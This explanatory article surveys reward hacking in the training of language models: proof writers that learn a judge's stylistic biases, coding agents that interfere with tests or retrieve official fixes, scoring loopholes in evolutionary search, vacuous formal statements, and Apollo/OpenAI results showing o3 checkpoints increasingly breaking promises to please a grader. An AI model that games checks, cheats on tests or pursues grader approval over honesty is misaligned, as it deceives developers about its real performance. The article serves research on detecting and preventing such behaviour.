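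The proof writer also had to assess its own proof, and this assessment carried 24% of the reward. If the verifier scores a proof 0, a writer that rates it perfect earns nothing, but one that accurately describes the faults earns 0.24. This rewards honesty as long as the verifier's score is correct. If a flawed proof fools the verifier, the writer can earn the full reward by rating it perfect.

As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder to find, so DeepSeek retrained the verifier on the new proofs. Experts labeled the proofs at first, but an automatic procedure replaced the experts in the last two iterations. It generated many independent analyses of each proof and checked each reported fault by majority vote. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no fault was confirmed, the procedure labeled the proof correct.

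Repeating the analysis greatly improves the chance of catching a flaw that the verifier sometimes finds. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of eight analyses finds it 57% of the time, and at least one of 64 finds it 99.9% of the time. But if the verifier never recognises a certain kind of flaw, the procedure labels proofs containing it as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept them. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

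In contests that experts marked, the finished model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged 20 of the 24 problems across three contests fully solved, and all 20 proofs had passed all 64 checks. On the other four, the model could usually identify what was wrong with its own proof.

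These marks are good evidence that the loop did not end with the learner exploiting the verifier, since the experts took no part in the final search. A comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier did the scoring and DeepSeek's model had been trained to satisfy it. The results also do not separate the effect of retraining the verifier from that of the meta-verifier or the large search.

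### Proof scores that rose for the wrong reasons

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) warned in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that current models often reward style or procedure instead of mathematical validity. In *MaxProof*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a training run in which this happened. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M2 model to write proofs, with a single language model judging each proof against a marking scheme. The training metrics looked healthy for several hundred iterations.

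MiniMax's *MaxProof* blog post compares the judge's scores with those of an independent scorer and gives figures for how the proofs changed:

| Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs with a high training score but a low independent score | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Length of the visible proof | 3,500 characters | 10,000 characters |
| Proofs that open with "To prove" or "To solve" | about 80% | 10% |
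| Proofs that open with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |

Most proofs also came to use the same template of numbered steps, a "Verification" section and a final-answer block, even when it did not suit the problem. Longer proofs were more likely to contain the keywords in the marking scheme. At the hardest point of an argument, the model often wrote "it can be shown" and moved on, and the judge rarely flagged the gap.

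The 8.0% is a share of all proofs, so the judge's false-accept rate, which is a share of wrong proofs only, was probably higher. But the independent scorer can also make mistakes, and the rise from 2.9% to 8.0% doesn't show how much the proofs themselves improved or declined. Chen and colleagues conclude that a long run against a single judge will very probably end in exploitation of that judge, though they document only one such run.

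They discovered the problem by examining the model's outputs in detail. Testing on held-out problems would not have been enough, because the private test set used the same judge. The company then built a dashboard that tracks nine signals, including proof length, repeated templates, opening phrases, vague transitions and the gap between training and test scores. None of these is an error in itself, but a change such as a sudden preference for "We are given" can be a sign that the model is adapting to the judge.

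### Accepting only what every judge accepts

For its next model, M3, MiniMax replaced the single judge with four layers:

1. Fixed rules give zero to empty, repetitive or overlong proofs.
2. A language model rewrites each proof in a standard form, removing stock openings and headings.
3. Three judges score the result. Two use the marking scheme, and one looks for errors without it.
4. The reward is the lowest of the three scores.

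Independent evidence supports the second layer. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, rephrasing a policy's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a model that scores reasoning steps.

The fourth layer reduces false accepts at the expense of more false rejects. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 10% of wrong proofs and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, independently of the others. A single judge has J = 0.8. If all three must accept, the false-accept rate falls to 0.1% but the false-reject rate rises to about 27%, so J falls to 0.73. The stricter rule is therefore slightly worse by Rad and colleagues' formula. MiniMax prefers it because the policy can learn to reproduce a false accept, whereas a false reject usually wastes only one attempt. This fits the planted-error experiments, in which systematic false accepts did far more damage than systematic false rejects.

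Real judges do not err independently, so the false-accept rate would fall less than this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) measures how much repeated judgement helps by comparing three versions of the Nemotron-3-Ultra model as verifiers on 300 proofs, with an independent jury's marks as the reference. One version accepted eight wrong proofs, a false-accept rate of 4.5%. Eight further judgements from a version trained by reinforcement learning removed six of those proofs, which reduced the rate to 1.1%. Eight judgements from the third version removed only two. The benefit of repetition therefore depends on whether the added judge detects errors that the first one misses. Of the 25 proofs that passed the final panel, 23 received full marks from the jury.

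Other developers have adopted similar rules. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a meta-verifier to reward its verifier, as DeepSeek did, and accepts a proof only if it passes all eight independent checks. M3's proof search starts with 32 candidates. To guard against a single false accept, it scores each candidate by the lowest of four checks and stops early only when two candidates have full marks.

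M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both above the human gold-medal threshold. The new judging system may have contributed to these scores, but MiniMax also changed the underlying model, the training data and the search.

### Rewards for programming agents

The same problem is common in programming. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, studies four sources of reward for models that write software:

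| Task | Source of the reward | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing existing software | Automatic tests, with a filter for bad tasks and a monitor for cheating | Far fewer successes obtained by cheating |
| Building web pages | A judge that operates the page in a browser | Less reward for sheer length than with a judge that only reads the code |
| Everyday programming requests | Users' comments and behaviour | A gain of 13.3 percentage points on a private benchmark |
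| Long projects | An agent that inspects and tests the finished program | Better training data than random selection |

Because each design serves a different kind of task, the results do not show which would work best on the same task. The software repairs provide the most detailed evidence. The tests look only at the finished code, so they cannot distinguish an agent that fixed a bug from one that found the official fix online. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the code's history and cut off internet access where a task did not need it. They then reviewed what agents did in training and how often each behaviour went with a pass:

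| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Interfering with the test system | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Looking up an outside fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the last two behaviours were associated with above-average success, so training was most likely to reinforce them. The lower figures do not prove that interference never works, because an agent may try it only after honest attempts fail.

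With the task filter and monitor in place, the rate of successes obtained by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three benchmarks, and the rate of honest successes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who saw only the test results would have mistaken the improvement for a decline.

Penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They confine the updates from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters and delete those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this removed even some forms of cheating that the monitor had not detected. The other approach is to harden the checker. In *SWE-Marathon*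 (2026), agents attempted exploits on 15 of 20 audited tasks, but none of the exploits earned a reward.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, so verifiers must keep changing with them. Their results support this for tests and judges that capture only part of what the user wants. The conclusion is too strong as a general law, because a fixed verifier with no exploitable errors would not need to change. The team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide every question about what programs do, but a verifier can avoid this limit by requiring a proof with each program and rejecting programs without one.

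### Loopholes in evolutionary search

An evolutionary search can exploit a scoring error without changing a model's weights. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that looks for mathematical objects with extreme properties. A language model proposes changes to programs, scoring code evaluates the objects they produce, and the best programs are changed further. The learner in this loop is the growing collection of programs. If a mistake in the scoring code raises an object's score, the error looks like a discovery, and the search builds on the program that produced it.

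Suppose the task is to place ten different points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 unit apart. The maximum is 20 pairs. If the scoring code treats distances as equal when they differ by less than a billionth, the search can put four points almost on top of one corner of a triangle with sides of length 1, and three almost on top of each of the other two. Every pair from different corners then counts, so the score is 4 × 3 + 4 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 33. Either exact arithmetic or a minimum distance between points removes this loophole.

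*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) applies a similar search to SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. A solver that answers "yes" can give an example that is easy to check. A "no" is much harder to check, and a solver that said "no" without searching would seem very fast. The paper reports that faulty solvers corrupted the reward signal and destabilised the loop. People had to build the verifier before the search began, because coding agents could not yet do so reliably.

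Exploitation is easier to correct in search than in model training, because the search returns a particular object or program that a person can test again with better code. When a model learns to exploit its verifier, that behavior is stored in its weights and may appear on tasks that nobody rechecks.

### Formal proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof checkers are the strongest verifiers in wide use. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof by fixed logical rules. Style, length and confident phrasing do not affect the result. If the kernel has no bugs, it never accepts a proof that fails to establish the formal statement.

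Gupta and Joshi note that the kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. Suppose a person wants to state a property of every prime between 24 and 30 but types 28 instead of 30. There are no primes between 24 and 28, so any claim about all of them is true, including that each equals 5. A learner can prove this vacuous statement without solving the intended problem, and accepting that proof as a solution to the intended problem is a false accept.

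A mistranslation can also make a correct claim unprovable. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. If the rule that a − b + b equals a is translated into a statement about natural numbers, it is false for a = 3 and b = 5, since the left side is 5. A learner that cannot prove the rule may then look weak even though the formal statement is false.

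The benchmarks that developers use to measure progress contain both kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings. Some of the problems, such as vacuous statements and loopholes in the software around the kernel, inflate scores, while others, such as unprovable statements, lower them. The audit confirmed 398 of the findings by mechanical proof, so the rest are less certain. The number of findings also doesn't measure how often a model in training would benefit from them.

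The risk grows if the learner or another model also writes the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi report that in one system that translates answers into formal statements before proving them, only 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct. AutoCedar's formal targets had the same weakness. A formal checker still makes the problem much smaller, because a person only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, perhaps a page of text, while the kernel checks a proof that may be thousands of lines long.

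### Learners that try to please the grader

Each exploit so far depends on a particular weakness, such as a judge's bias toward long proofs. A more general strategy is to work out what the grader will reward and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way and earn the same reward, so training does not favour either.

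Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and OpenAI, test whether a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. They train two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. Both copies then get a programming task they can finish only by breaking a promise. A model that ignores the grader should not break the promise more often when it thinks the grader favours doing so.

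They applied this test to two checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A broader test used 14 programming evaluations and harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. The model again increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular rather than more obedient to documents in general.

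The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets drew attention to honesty, so the gap between the copies' rates is more informative than either rate alone. The checkpoints also come from a single run, reported only by Apollo and OpenAI. The results do not apply directly to the publicly released o3, which had further training.

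In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that learning to cheat on tests was associated with a stronger tendency to follow the grader's preference. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat shifted towards that preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The rise during training may not happen in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the rise. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Both results can be right, because the models and their training differ, but nobody has yet shown which difference matters.

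### When varied training favours reward-seeking

A trait can spread in training without causing any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts. The selection term is the covariance between the trait and the reward. The transmission term covers changes in the trait itself from one step to the next.

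If an answer either has a trait or lacks it, the selection term (the covariance between trait and weight) equals the trait's frequency times the average weight of the answers that have it, because the weights in a group of answers average zero. Suppose 10% of a model's proofs open with "We are given" and their average weight is +0.3. The selection term is then 0.03, so the phrase tends to spread, whether the judge rewards it or it merely accompanies better proofs. Egashira and colleagues' experiment with trigger phrases relied on the same two quantities, frequency and average advantage. *Trait Hitchhiking* trained a model on school mathematics and tracked patterns in its internal activity. A pattern's initial correlation with reward indicated whether it would rise or fall, but not by how much.

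*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

In Rad and colleagues' equation, if the spread of rewards stays about constant, the share p of a rare strategy that earns more reward approximately follows dp/dt = cp², where c is a constant. The strategy becomes common after a time of about 1/(cp₀), where p₀ is its initial share.

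Now divide the training equally among n kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1/n of the updates. If its initial share on that kind is q₀, it takes off after about n/(cq₀). A strategy that works everywhere benefits from every update, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to the others. It therefore takes off first if

n > q₀ / p₀

If the model uses a task-specific trick in 1% of its attempts and reasons about the grader in 0.01%, reward-seeking dominates once there are more than 100 kinds of task. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in a more detailed toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it dominates, and the boundary where this happens is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

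Varied tasks therefore protect against exploits that work on only one kind of task, like the gaps in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, but they also favor a learner that can look for a different gap in each task. The o3 results are consistent with this prediction but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues had no matching run with less varied tasks.
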